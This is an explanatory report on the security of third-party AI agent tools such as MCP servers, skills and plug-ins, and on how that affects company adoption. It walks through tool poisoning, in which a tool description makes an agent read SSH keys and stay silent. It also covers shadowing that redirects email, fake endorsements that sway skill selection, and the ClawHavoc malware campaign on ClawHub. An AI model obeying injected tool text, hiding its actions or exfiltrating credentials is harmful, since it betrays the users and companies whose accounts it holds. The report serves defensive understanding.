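# Security of Third-Party Tools for AI Agents and Its Effect on Company Adoption

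## What third-party agent tools are and what access they receive

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A chatbot replies to questions with text, but an agent built on the same model can also use other software to search a mailbox, change a customer record or run a program. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such a system as a large language model (LLM) combined with external tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. An LLM is a model that takes in text and generates more text.

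Few companies write all the tools their agents use. A third-party tool is an add-on written by someone other than the agent's maker or the company using it. It may come from a large software supplier, a start-up or a hobbyist with a public code repository. Installing one brings an outsider's code, and often written instructions, into a system that can read the company's email and act in its name. The safety of these tools therefore affects how far companies are willing to use agents. In the 2026 guidance, six agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

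### The kinds of tool, and who runs them

Developers once had to connect each model to each outside service by hand. That began to change in 2023, according to Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plug-ins and function calling, a structured way for a model to request an operation from other software. Other companies opened plug-in stores, but a tool built for one platform generally did not work on another. In November 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call external tools. Products that have adopted it include ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

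An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this standard. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's own computer, from remote servers, which run on someone else's infrastructure and which the user adds by entering a web address. The host is the application the employee sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It connects to the servers and carries messages between them and the model.

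A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill for reviewing code might contain a page of text telling the agent to read every source file, run an included script on each and write a report. Writing a skill takes no programming, and Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* mentions product managers and analysts among the people who write them. Skills began with Claude, but the format has been an open standard since December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*.

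A plug-in is an installable bundle that may contain skills, MCP servers and other code. Most plug-ins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come from a marketplace, which Anthropic defines as a catalogue of plug-ins and where to fetch them. One party can therefore run the catalogue while another controls the code. This is also true of many MCP registries ("registry" is the usual word for a catalogue that mainly serves software). Four of the six registries that Li and Gao studied are indexes whose entries point to files on GitHub or personal websites.

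Many of these tools give an agent access to an account the company already has with an online service, such as a mailbox, a ticketing system or a code repository.

| | Who usually writes it | Where its files sit | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | A software supplier or an independent developer | A code repository or registry | The employee's computer |
| Remote MCP server | The supplier of an online service, or another outside developer | The operator's infrastructure | The operator's infrastructure |
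| Skill | Anyone who can write instructions | A shared folder, repository or marketplace | Its text goes to the model; its scripts run where the agent runs |
| Plug-in | Any of the above | Usually a repository that a marketplace lists | Depends on the parts inside |
| Connected online service | Its supplier | The supplier's infrastructure | The supplier's infrastructure |

### One request, step by step

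Suppose a customer support employee has added two MCP servers to the host, one for the mailbox and one for the ticketing system, and types, "Summarise today's customer emails and open a ticket for each complaint." Li and Gao determined what happens next by logging the requests that a host sent to OpenAI's models and the outputs the models returned.

1. When the host starts, it asks each server what it offers. Each server replies with a list of tools, and every entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the official specification that covers this exchange, the sample entry is a weather tool with the description "Get current weather information for a location".
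2. The host sends the model one request. It contains the host's own standing instructions, the full list of tools with their descriptions, and the conversation so far, including the employee's sentence.
3. The model matches the sentence against the descriptions and outputs the name of a tool with the inputs to give it: search the mailbox, today's date. The model runs nothing itself.
4. The host passes the call to the mail server. The four hosts that Li and Gao examined ask the user to confirm each call by default, but they also have an automatic mode that skips the question.
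5. The mail server presents a credential to the email service, fetches the messages and returns them to the host as text.
6. The host adds that text to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which now calls the ticketing tool for the first complaint. The loop repeats until no calls remain, and the model writes its summary.

The employee wrote a single sentence and never chose a tool, because the Model Context Protocol is designed to let the model choose. Its specification requires hosts to obtain the user's consent before any tool call, but the protocol cannot enforce this rule.

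By the end, the model has received standing instructions from the host's maker, tool descriptions from two outside developers, a request from the employee, and an email from every customer who wrote in that day.

### Instructions and data in one stream

All those words reach the model as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which of them carry authority. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is because an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Nothing in that process marks one passage as a command and another as material to work on.

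Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV asking a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. In the support example, any customer could try the same thing by email, without access to the company's systems. A tool's author has a more direct route, because the tool's description reaches the model before the employee types anything. Prompt injection in a tool's description is called tool poisoning.

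Mixing commands with data is an old engineering mistake. Telephone networks once carried control tones on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right note could operate the switch. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the fix was to move the commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command, and developers solved it with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that LLMs will ever have an equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions over anything in the data, or mark outside text as data. Both measures make attacks harder, but neither creates a real boundary, so David C advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model can be fooled. The maintainers of the Model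 Context Protocol (MCP) also accept, in a March 2026 post on its official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), that LLMs cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page, email or calendar event.

### The access that a tool inherits

An injected instruction can do only as much harm as the agent's tools allow, which is often a great deal. A local MCP server is an ordinary program that runs under the employee's account. Unless restricted, it can open any file the employee can and reach the same parts of the company's network. The mail server in the example needs only the mailbox, but it could also read the employee's documents and stored passwords. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises host makers to warn users that servers run with the host application's privileges, and to confine servers to a sandbox, a closed-off environment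 with limited access to files and the network.

The Model Context Protocol project does not consider this inheritance a flaw to fix. Its *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", meaning that it can run any commands its author chooses. The important decision is therefore whether to install the server. Much the same applies to scripts inside a skill, which run with the agent's permissions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they are approving when they accept a skill and what the skill can then do.

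A remote server has no such access to the employee's computer. It receives the inputs that the model sends and, in most useful cases, a credential for an online service. This is often an OAuth token, which lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The user signs in once and approves a list of permissions, known as scopes, and the service then issues the token. Anyone who holds a copy of the token can generally use it until it expires or someone revokes it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a paper from the US National Security Agency, criticises the MCP specification for leaving expiry and revocation to whoever builds each server.

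Tools often receive more access than the task requires. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users grant this server blanket access, so its tools may be able to read and write in all of a user's repositories, private and public, even when the task concerns only one.

Local servers hold credentials too. In a sample configuration that Li and Gao reproduce, the GitHub server runs inside a container, a common form of sandbox, and receives the user's GitHub token in the settings that the host passes to it. The container keeps the server away from the user's other files but doesn't limit what the server can do on GitHub.

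### Mistakes and malice

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. By compromising one tool, an attacker gains access to the companies that use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an invented company whose agent sorts customer support tickets. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only once, and the attacker moves from customer accounts to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

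The developers of that scheduling component may have meant no harm. A tool can be vulnerable, meaning it contains a mistake that someone else can exploit, or malicious, meaning its author intended the harm. As an example of a vulnerable tool, Mohiuddin, in a draft on MCP security circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, cites public reports that a server for fetching web pages in the MCP project's own repository did not check where an address led. An outsider who could influence the address might use the server to reach pages inside a private network. As an example of a malicious tool, Liu and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL, a security vendor's research team, turned a skill for making GIF images into one that silently downloaded and ran ransomware.

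A company can keep a vulnerable tool once its author has fixed it, but it has to remove a malicious one and should assume that the attacker has copied every credential the tool could reach. Hijacked tools fall in between, because the author is honest but the update is malicious.

Published figures often combine these cases. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberately harmful code, careless code, and patterns that are neither but could enable harm, such as access to more files than a skill needs. They say their detection method cannot reliably separate the three. For example, a skill that sends data to an outside address may be making a backup or stealing the data, and the code can look much the same. Readers therefore cannot treat the percentage of skills that are "vulnerable" by this definition as the percentage that are attacks.

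### How agent tools differ from software libraries

Companies have long run strangers' code in the form of software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. Most modern software depends on many of them. Liu and colleagues compare skills and MCP servers with packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, and find that all three can run code without a sandbox and reach users after minimal vetting. Stealing a maintainer's account, or publishing a package under a name that resembles a popular one, can work as well for an attacker with agent tools as with libraries.

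A programmer calls a library at a fixed point in a program, and a colleague can read and test that line. An agent tool instead runs when the model selects it based on its description, possibly in a combination with other tools that nobody has tried before. If the tool runs on a remote server, there may also be no installed copy to inspect, because the code stays with the server's operator.

The other addition is natural language. Unlike a library's documentation, which has no effect on a running program, an agent tool's description goes to the model along with everything else and can influence the agent even in a session where the tool is never called. A skill can consist entirely of prose, and Liu and colleagues note that its author can get past checks that look only at code by writing harmful instructions in plain English. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that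 agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which lets a publisher increase a tool's use without improving the software.

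## Why new tools appear faster than they are reviewed

To review an agent tool properly, someone has to read its code and its written instructions and, ideally, run it before a user installs it. Most public catalogues that researchers have examined require much less, and the number of tools has grown very quickly since late 2024.

### How many tools there are

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted the tools on public MCP servers, whereas Li and Gao counted the servers listed in registries. For *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026), Chen, An and colleagues built a collection, MCPZoo, from public code repositories. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of two large skill catalogues, ClawHub and skills.sh.

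| Count | Date | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,057 MCP servers | June to July 2025 | All listings in six registries, including repeats and empty entries | Li and Gao |
| 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers | November 2024 to February 2026 | Servers on GitHub and Smithery that clearly define their tools | Stein |
| 64,611 unique MCP servers | July 2026 | What remains of 113,927 servers without the duplicates | Chen and colleagues |
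| Over 67,000 skills | May 2026 | The latest public versions of skills on ClawHub | Gao and colleagues |
| Over 1.3 million skills | 18 October 2026 | All listings on skills.sh | Gao and colleagues |

These figures count servers differently, so they do not form a single growth curve. Li and Gao's total is more than three times Stein's, although they collected it seven months earlier. They added up the listings of six registries, so a server that appears in four of them counts four times. Stein started with 73,338 candidates and dropped duplicates, GitHub projects with no stars (user bookmarks), and entries that were not servers or did not clearly define any tools.

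In Stein's data, the public total rose from about 4,888 tools in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. AI now writes much of the code for these tools. Stein found traces of AI coding agents in 6% of servers published in January 2025 and in 62% of those published in February 2026. The true shares are probably higher, because the method detects only clearly labelled traces.

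The tools that people install have also become more powerful. Stein separates tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months, though they make up only 36% of the tools released. The download data cover just 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein had to treat each download as one use of every tool on the server. A download shows that someone installed a server, which is weaker evidence of use than a record of an agent calling it.

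Even so, the trend makes a missed threat more harmful. Much of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Fewer servers can make payments, but their number grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### What publishers must do, and what marketplaces check

A remote MCP server needs only a web address, not a listing. Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, notes in *Exposed by Design* that developers often put such servers on general hosting services, which give each one a public address without requiring authentication. By May 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, could find more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints. Many servers are short-lived. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one run of tests in July 2026, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

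Publishers who wanted a listing faced few obstacles in mid-2025. The four registries in Li and Gao's study that work as indexes (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) required a link to the server's files. Li and Gao found no meaningful vetting of what the link led to, and the registries' contents support this finding. On mcp.so, 6.75% of the links were dead. On MCP Store, about 4% of the servers were empty and 10% had no README, the file that explains how to install and use a program. Smithery hosts servers itself, but 5,405 of its 7,682 entries (70%) offered no tools.

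The same study found nine GitHub access tokens that publishers had apparently forgotten to remove from the sample configurations they posted on mcp.so. Five still worked in early July 2025. A simple automatic check could have caught most of these faults. Registries that let them through were unlikely to catch a deliberately disguised attack.

Names receive little scrutiny either. On npm, Li and Gao identified 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many may be honest projects that connect to the same service, but a user cannot tell from the name which, if any, comes from the service's own developers.

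The MCP project also runs an official registry, which describes each entry in a standard file called server.json. In February 2026 it was about a tenth the size of Smithery, according to Stein. Its rules therefore apply to a small share of the available tools, and publishers who do not want to meet them can list their tools elsewhere.

The large skill catalogues now use scanners, programs that inspect a tool and report suspected vulnerabilities or malicious behaviour. Gao and colleagues describe how skills.sh displays reports from three scanners (Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk), which leaves much of the judgement to the user. ClawHub, which has already had a malware campaign, uses scanner results in its own publication review. It combines an analysis of the skill's code with results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses for known threats, and SkillSpector, an Nvidia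 scanner for skills.

Scanner coverage is uneven, however. Gao and colleagues collected 1,082 candidate records of skills that seemed to be on both platforms, but only 386 had reports they could trace from all four scanners they wanted to compare. When a skill has several reports, they often disagree, so someone still has to decide which to believe.

### How submissions turn into live threats

A simple model shows how the volume of submissions affects users. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real marketplace.

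Suppose that a marketplace receives 500 submissions a day and that 1% of them, or five, are malicious. Review catches 90% of these, so on average one malicious tool gets through every two days. If the marketplace then takes 10 days to find and remove each one, about five are live at any time:

500 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) × 10 = 5

The result is proportional to the number of submissions, so a marketplace that receives ten times as many must improve tenfold on another factor to keep the result the same.

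| Submissions per day | Malicious tools caught at entry | Days to remove the rest | Malicious tools live at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 10 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 1 | 5 |

The second row assumes that review stays equally good at ten times the volume, which is optimistic if people do any of the work. Suppose reviewers can handle only 500 submissions a day and submissions double to 1,000. If the marketplace publishes the other 500 unchecked, all five malicious tools among them get through each day, along with the usual half a tool from the reviewed group. That makes 5.5 a day, or 55 live at any time, eleven times as many as before submissions doubled. The marketplace could instead hold back what it cannot review, but its queue would then grow by 500 tools a day.

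Five hundred new skills a day is modest by current standards. At that rate, a catalogue would take about seven years to reach the 1.3 million skills that skills.sh listed in October 2026.

The model leaves out how many people install each tool, although one malicious tool that imitates a popular product could reach thousands of companies and do more harm than five that nobody uses. It also treats the malicious share as fixed, but attackers can easily submit many variants of a tool once they learn that some get through.

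### Who pays for review

AI coding agents and free hosting have made tools easy to publish, but reviewing them still takes skilled work. Even getting a tool to run can be difficult. Chen and colleagues built a system of AI agents to install MCP servers and to diagnose and repair faults. Of the 64,611 unique servers they collected, they could run and test a little over 37,000.

Remote servers present a different problem, because outsiders often cannot access them. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test the login process of 1,118 servers but were left with 119. Of the rest, hundreds were duplicates, 316 were behind companies' access controls, and 207 failed to connect or run.

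False alarms add to the review work. If the review in the model also flags 5% of the 495 honest submissions each day, it produces about 25 false alarms and 4.5 correct ones. Someone has to examine every flagged submission or turn away honest publishers.

A marketplace bears that cost immediately, in wages and lost listings. Its benefit from rejecting a malicious tool is much less visible, because the harm would have fallen on a company whose agent used the tool. That company would have had to replace its credentials and deal with any stolen data. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality, and decision-makers usually spend too little on preventing such harm. Marketplaces also compete on size. In 2025 MCP Store advertised more than 20,000 servers, a number that strict review could only reduce.

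Reputation partly counteracts this. Stein identified a group of "official" servers from registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google. These servers provide only 8,469 of the 177,436 tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million server downloads, so most downloads in that data are from companies with a reputation to protect.

A marketplace that hosts servers can also set a safe default for all of them. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server hosted by Smithery allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. That 35% is only seven servers, so the exact figure means little. The difference arises because Smithery puts a login in front of every server it hosts, so publishers do not have to remember to add one.

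### Popularity and badges as a substitute

Companies that cannot review every tool may rely on shortcuts, such as choosing servers with many stars or a "verified" badge. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* examined whether these signals indicate security. TrendAI sells products that monitor traffic between agents and MCP servers, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Between November 2025 and March 2026, TrendAI researchers collected information on 9,695 servers from GitHub and three MCP directories. They matched this with the results of an earlier automated security audit, which people had partly checked by hand. The audit had flagged 5,832 of the servers. TrendAI excluded 3,573 whose only fault was a lack of authentication. The remaining 2,259 servers, 23% of the sample, had 4,982 issues in total. Missing authentication accounts for 2,054 of these issues because TrendAI still counted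 it on servers that had other faults. Most of the rest are coding mistakes, such as failing to restrict which files a tool can open.

The average number of issues per server hardly changed with the number of stars and did not fall with development activity. Verified servers averaged nearly as many issues as unverified ones, possibly because directories verify different things. Some inspect code, while others confirm who owns a server or track its stars and visitors. A badge can therefore identify the publisher correctly without providing any information about the code. One commercial supplier of software for connecting company databases had 77 issues across seven servers, some of which were meant for financial and personnel systems.

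The comparison counts issues without adjusting for the amount of code, so a popular server with many features may have fewer mistakes per line than an obscure one with the same number of issues. TrendAI also describes its star groups as groups of affected servers. If the averages cover only those, they cannot show whether popular servers are affected less often. The three directories other than GitHub listed only 604, 844 and 512 of the servers, so their badges could cover only a fraction of the sample. The study gives companies good reason not to accept stars or badges in place of a review, but it does not establish that popular servers are as risky as unknown ones.

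### How MCP's authentication rules changed

The MCP project writes the protocol but does not control most marketplaces. Since 2024 it has steadily tightened the rules for authentication, which establishes who is connecting to a server, and authorization, which determines what they may do there. These rules protect a server and the accounts behind it from outsiders, but offer little protection against the server's own author, who can follow them all and still publish a malicious tool.

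The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients (the part of the host application that connects to servers) and servers agree on their own methods (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). Zhou and colleagues link this to MCP's origins as a way of connecting tools on the user's own computer, where a separate login mattered less.

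As remote servers spread, the Model Context Protocol's revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, according to the protocol's changelog. The framework required PKCE, a safeguard that stops an attacker who intercepts only the login code from using it. The client creates a one-time secret and sends only a scrambled version of it when the login begins. After the user approves, the client receives a code and must present the original secret to exchange the code for a token.

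On 18 June 2025 the MCP project changed the protocol so that MCP servers no longer had to log users in or issue tokens, because a dedicated authorization server would do both (Parecki, 2025). Clients must also now name the server for which they want a token (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A malicious server that receives a token meant for itself should then be unable to use it at the company's mail server, provided that the mail server checks which server the token names.

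The next revision, on 25 November 2025, addressed excessive permissions by letting a server request more when a task requires them, so users need not grant everything at the start (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also recommended that clients identify themselves with a web address that holds their details. Many clients had previously relied on dynamic client registration, in which a client registers automatically with an authorization server it has not used before.

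The revision of 28 July 2026 addressed confusion between authorization servers, which handle logins. A host may connect to dozens of MCP servers, each with its own authorization server. In a "mix-up" attack, a malicious authorization server tricks the client into handing over a code that an honest one issued. According to the release-candidate post from Model Context Protocol (2026), this type of attack is more prevalent in MCP because one client deals with so many servers. Clients must now check the issuer's name, when the response includes one, before they redeem a code. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients to reuse one authorization server's credentials with another, and it deprecates dynamic client registration, so new software should no longer adopt it.

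### Why deployed servers lag behind

A new revision of the specification doesn't change a running server until its operator updates it. In a May 2026 study, more than a year after OAuth entered the specification, Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

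Padilla reports a higher figure from July 2026, with 91.8% of 414 servers lacking OAuth. This figure includes servers that use a fixed key. By the same definition, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be about 70%. Padilla sampled servers that could be tested from outside, which may have over-represented those without a login.

Many of these operators are not breaking any rule. The version of the Model Context Protocol specification before the July 2026 revision still described authorization as optional. Under that version, remote servers that support authorization "should" follow the OAuth rules, which in standards writing means a strong recommendation.

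Operators who want to comply face considerable work. Authorization takes up most of the time developers spend integrating MCP, according to the protocol's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That release also removed sessions from the protocol, so some operators had to rewrite other parts of their servers to adopt it.

They also depend on other people's software. A new login method is no use to a server if its users' clients do not support it, and Stack Overflow (2026) advised developers to check client support before building. In January 2026 it described the June 2025 rules as more widely implemented than the November 2025 rules. Even Anthropic was still rolling out support for the latest release across Claude products on the day it was published, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

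To avoid breaking existing software, the project now keeps deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months. Dynamic client registration can therefore remain until at least July 2027. Zhou and colleagues found that 46% of the servers with OAuth supported it, and 96.6% of those they tested had flaws in how they handled registration.

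## How a tool's text and code can take over an agent

A tool's author controls what the model reads about the tool, what the tool sends back, and any of the tool's code that runs on the user's computer. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through each of these, and in early 2026 attackers used hundreds of skills to spread password-stealing software.

### How tool poisoning works

Tool poisoning works because tool descriptions reach the model before it chooses a tool. The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which the security company published in April 2025 with a demonstration on the code editor Cursor. The researchers wrote an MCP server whose only tool appeared to add two numbers. The attack worked as follows:

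1. The user connects the server, and Cursor passes the tool's description to the model. Besides a line about addition, the description contains an instruction to read two private files and copy their contents into a spare input field. One file holds the settings of the user's other MCP servers, often with credentials. The other is an SSH key, which logs the user in to other computers.
2. The user asks for a simple sum. The model selects the adding tool, but reads the two files first.
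3. Cursor asks the user to approve the call. Its dialog shows the tool's name and a shortened version of the inputs, so the key is not visible.
4. The user approves, and the server receives the files along with the numbers. The description also contained an instruction to keep quiet about the files, so the model talks about arithmetic instead.

The user did consent to a tool call, but had no way of knowing what was in it.

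A company that sold security software for agents ran this test on one product in early 2025. The underlying weakness remains. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined eleven frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, and one setup that connected directly to OpenAI's models. All twelve passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them. The researchers sent five reports about this to four vendors, and the vendors rejected all five.

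Shaikh and Montaruli also point out that an attack can come through more than a tool's description. The model also reads the notes that explain each input field and whatever the tool returns after a call. A tool with a harmless description can therefore still attack the agent the first time the agent calls it.

### How one tool changes the use of another

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious server with another adding tool. The adding tool's description included a false technical note that the email tool had to send all messages to a particular address. The agent never called the adding tool, but when the user asked it to email someone, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead and did not mention the change.

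Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It works because the model reads all the tool descriptions together and uses them to decide how to use each tool. Honest descriptions often refer to other tools, for example to explain that a search should come before an edit, and the model cannot reliably tell who has authority over which tool.

Shadowing also makes an attack harder to investigate. The log contains a call to the trusted email tool and none to the malicious server, so the only visible sign is the wrong recipient. A company that reviews only the tools its agents call would miss the cause. Disconnecting tools that a task does not need reduces this risk.

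The software developer Simon Willison calls such cases confused deputy attacks. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate powers and misuses them on an outsider's behalf. Here the agent is the deputy, and the attacker doesn't need access to the email account because the agent already has it.

A tool's description can also lead an agent to choose it more often than it should. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, had an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash choose between skills after seeing only their names, descriptions and requested permissions. A malicious skill that only copied an honest skill's description won 9.9% of the time. With invented ratings and endorsements, it won in 68 of 149 cases (45.6%). Blunt commands to select the skill were much less effective, succeeding in 9 of 192 cases (4.7%).

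### Skills that mislead the agent or the user

At first, an agent sees only each skill's name, location and short description (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026, *Skill-Inject*). It opens the full instructions when it decides that the skill suits the task.

Harmful instructions in a skill are hard to guard against because a skill is supposed to consist of instructions, and the agent has to work out which ones are harmful. A command in a customer's email, by contrast, is out of place, and developers can train a model to be suspicious of it. Schmotz and colleagues give the example of a skill for making presentations that includes a line about backing up every edited file to a central server. That line could be good practice or theft, depending on whether the company or an attacker owns the server.

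A skill's written instructions may also only tell the agent to run one of its scripts. In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, agents carried out plainly harmful actions 62.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a script and 53.7% when it was in the text. For actions whose harm depended on context, the rates were 71.8% for scripts and 53.8% for text. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it.

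Some skills target the user instead of the agent. Their documentation has a "Prerequisites" section with instructions for installing a supposedly required helper program, which is actually malware. The skill itself may contain almost no code, because the user downloads the malware from somewhere else. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes this method.

People fall for false setup steps because real tools require similar ones. Users of new AI software are accustomed to installing extra components and pasting commands into a terminal, a window for typing commands. *ClawHavoc*, by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy (Antiy CERT), argues that technical experience can increase the risk, because an engineer opens a terminal without much thought, while a novice may never manage to open one. An agent with permission to run commands may also carry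 out the false step itself.

### The ClawHub campaign

The largest documented use of this trick was on ClawHub, the official skill marketplace for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, where it can run commands, open files and use online accounts. It became very popular in early 2026, when its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. According to Antiy CERT, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub.

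Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill, a supposed trading bot, to 27 January 2026. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills. The security company Koi disclosed the attack on 1 February and named the main campaign ClawHavoc.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists the skills' advertised uses. The largest group, 111 skills, was advertised as tools for cryptocurrency wallets. Another 57 were for summarising or downloading YouTube videos, and 51 were for financial data and social media trends. A further 28 were presented as automatic updaters, and 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own installation tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Most of these skills would appeal to individuals, but 17 were advertised as connecting an agent to Google Workspace, which many companies use for email and documents.

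The skills looked professional. Antiy CERT found 500 to 700 lines of documentation, probably written with AI, that detailed features and typical uses. The false prerequisite was in the setup instructions, which told Windows users to download and run a program and Mac users to paste a command into the terminal.

On Windows, the program was a trojan that could record keystrokes and capture passwords and other credentials. On a Mac, the command installed Atomic Stealer, a malware product that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. It displayed a fake request for the user's system password and then collected:

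- passwords from the Mac's built-in password store, and saved data from web browsers
- the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram sessions and chat logs
- files from the desktop and documents folders
- SSH keys and the history of commands typed in the terminal

The last of these matter most to an employer, because an engineer who installed a YouTube tool on a work laptop could have given attackers the keys to the company's servers.

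Six of the malicious skills Koi found were not part of the main campaign. Three used a different fake program. Two provided a working search of a betting market, but running it also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The last, a weather tool, sent OpenClaw's settings file off the computer. That file can contain the keys to a user's paid AI services.

Koi's list of stolen data describes what the malware was built to take, not confirmed losses. Download counts do not measure losses either. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available in early February, with 14,285 downloads in total, but a download did no harm until someone followed the setup instructions, and automated downloads may have inflated the count.

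### How the counts fit together

Reports of the campaign give very different numbers of malicious skills. *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) is an early report from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team.

| Malicious skills | Period or date | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 230 | 27 January to 1 February 2026 | Skills on ClawHub and GitHub | ThaiCERT |
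| 341 of 2,857 | About 1 February | All skills on ClawHub at the time | Koi |
| 1,184 | Up to 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's full upload history, including removed ones | Antiy CERT |
| 824 of more than 10,700 | 16 February | Koi's continued scan as ClawHub grew | Koi |

Koi found 341 malicious skills, 12% of those on ClawHub at the time, and attributes 335 of them to ClawHavoc. Antiy CERT counted 1,184, but dividing that by the 3,498 skills on ClawHub when it published its report would not give a comparable percentage, because ClawHub had already removed most of the malicious ones.

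Much of the gap between 341 and 1,184 seems to come from timing. Antiy CERT's timeline lists about 390 malicious skills up to the end of January, which is close to Koi's 341. If that timeline is complete, nearly 800 more arrived in the first five days of February. But timing doesn't explain everything, because Koi's count on 16 February was only 824. Koi may have missed packages that ClawHub removed between scans, or the two companies may have used different criteria.

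The share of skills judged malicious depends on the criteria used. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of LLM security risks, judged only 49 (about 2%) "likely malicious", while Koi's figure was 12% for a marketplace of similar size.

The sources also disagree about how many skills came from one account, hightower6eu. By 2 February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 of the account's skills, found all of them malicious, and noted that the number was still growing. Antiy CERT attributes 354 uploads to the account on 31 January alone and 677 by 5 February. The 677 may include skills uploaded after VirusTotal's count, but that count may also have been incomplete because it covered only the skills VirusTotal had analysed.

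The campaign used several publisher accounts, so banning the most active one would have left much of it in place. Antiy CERT names 12 publishers, and the second largest uploaded 390 packages. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* describes skills cloned dozens of times under slightly different names and gives examples from devbd1, an account not among those 12. One of devbd1's skills is also on Koi's ClawHavoc list.

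### What ClawHub changed, and what remained

ClawHub's operators removed malicious skills by hand and added a reporting button. If three different users report a skill, ClawHub hides it automatically.

The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that ClawHub began scanning skills automatically later in February, in partnership with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of each new skill and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database. If there is none, it uploads the whole skill, and an AI model analyses what the instructions and scripts would do. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

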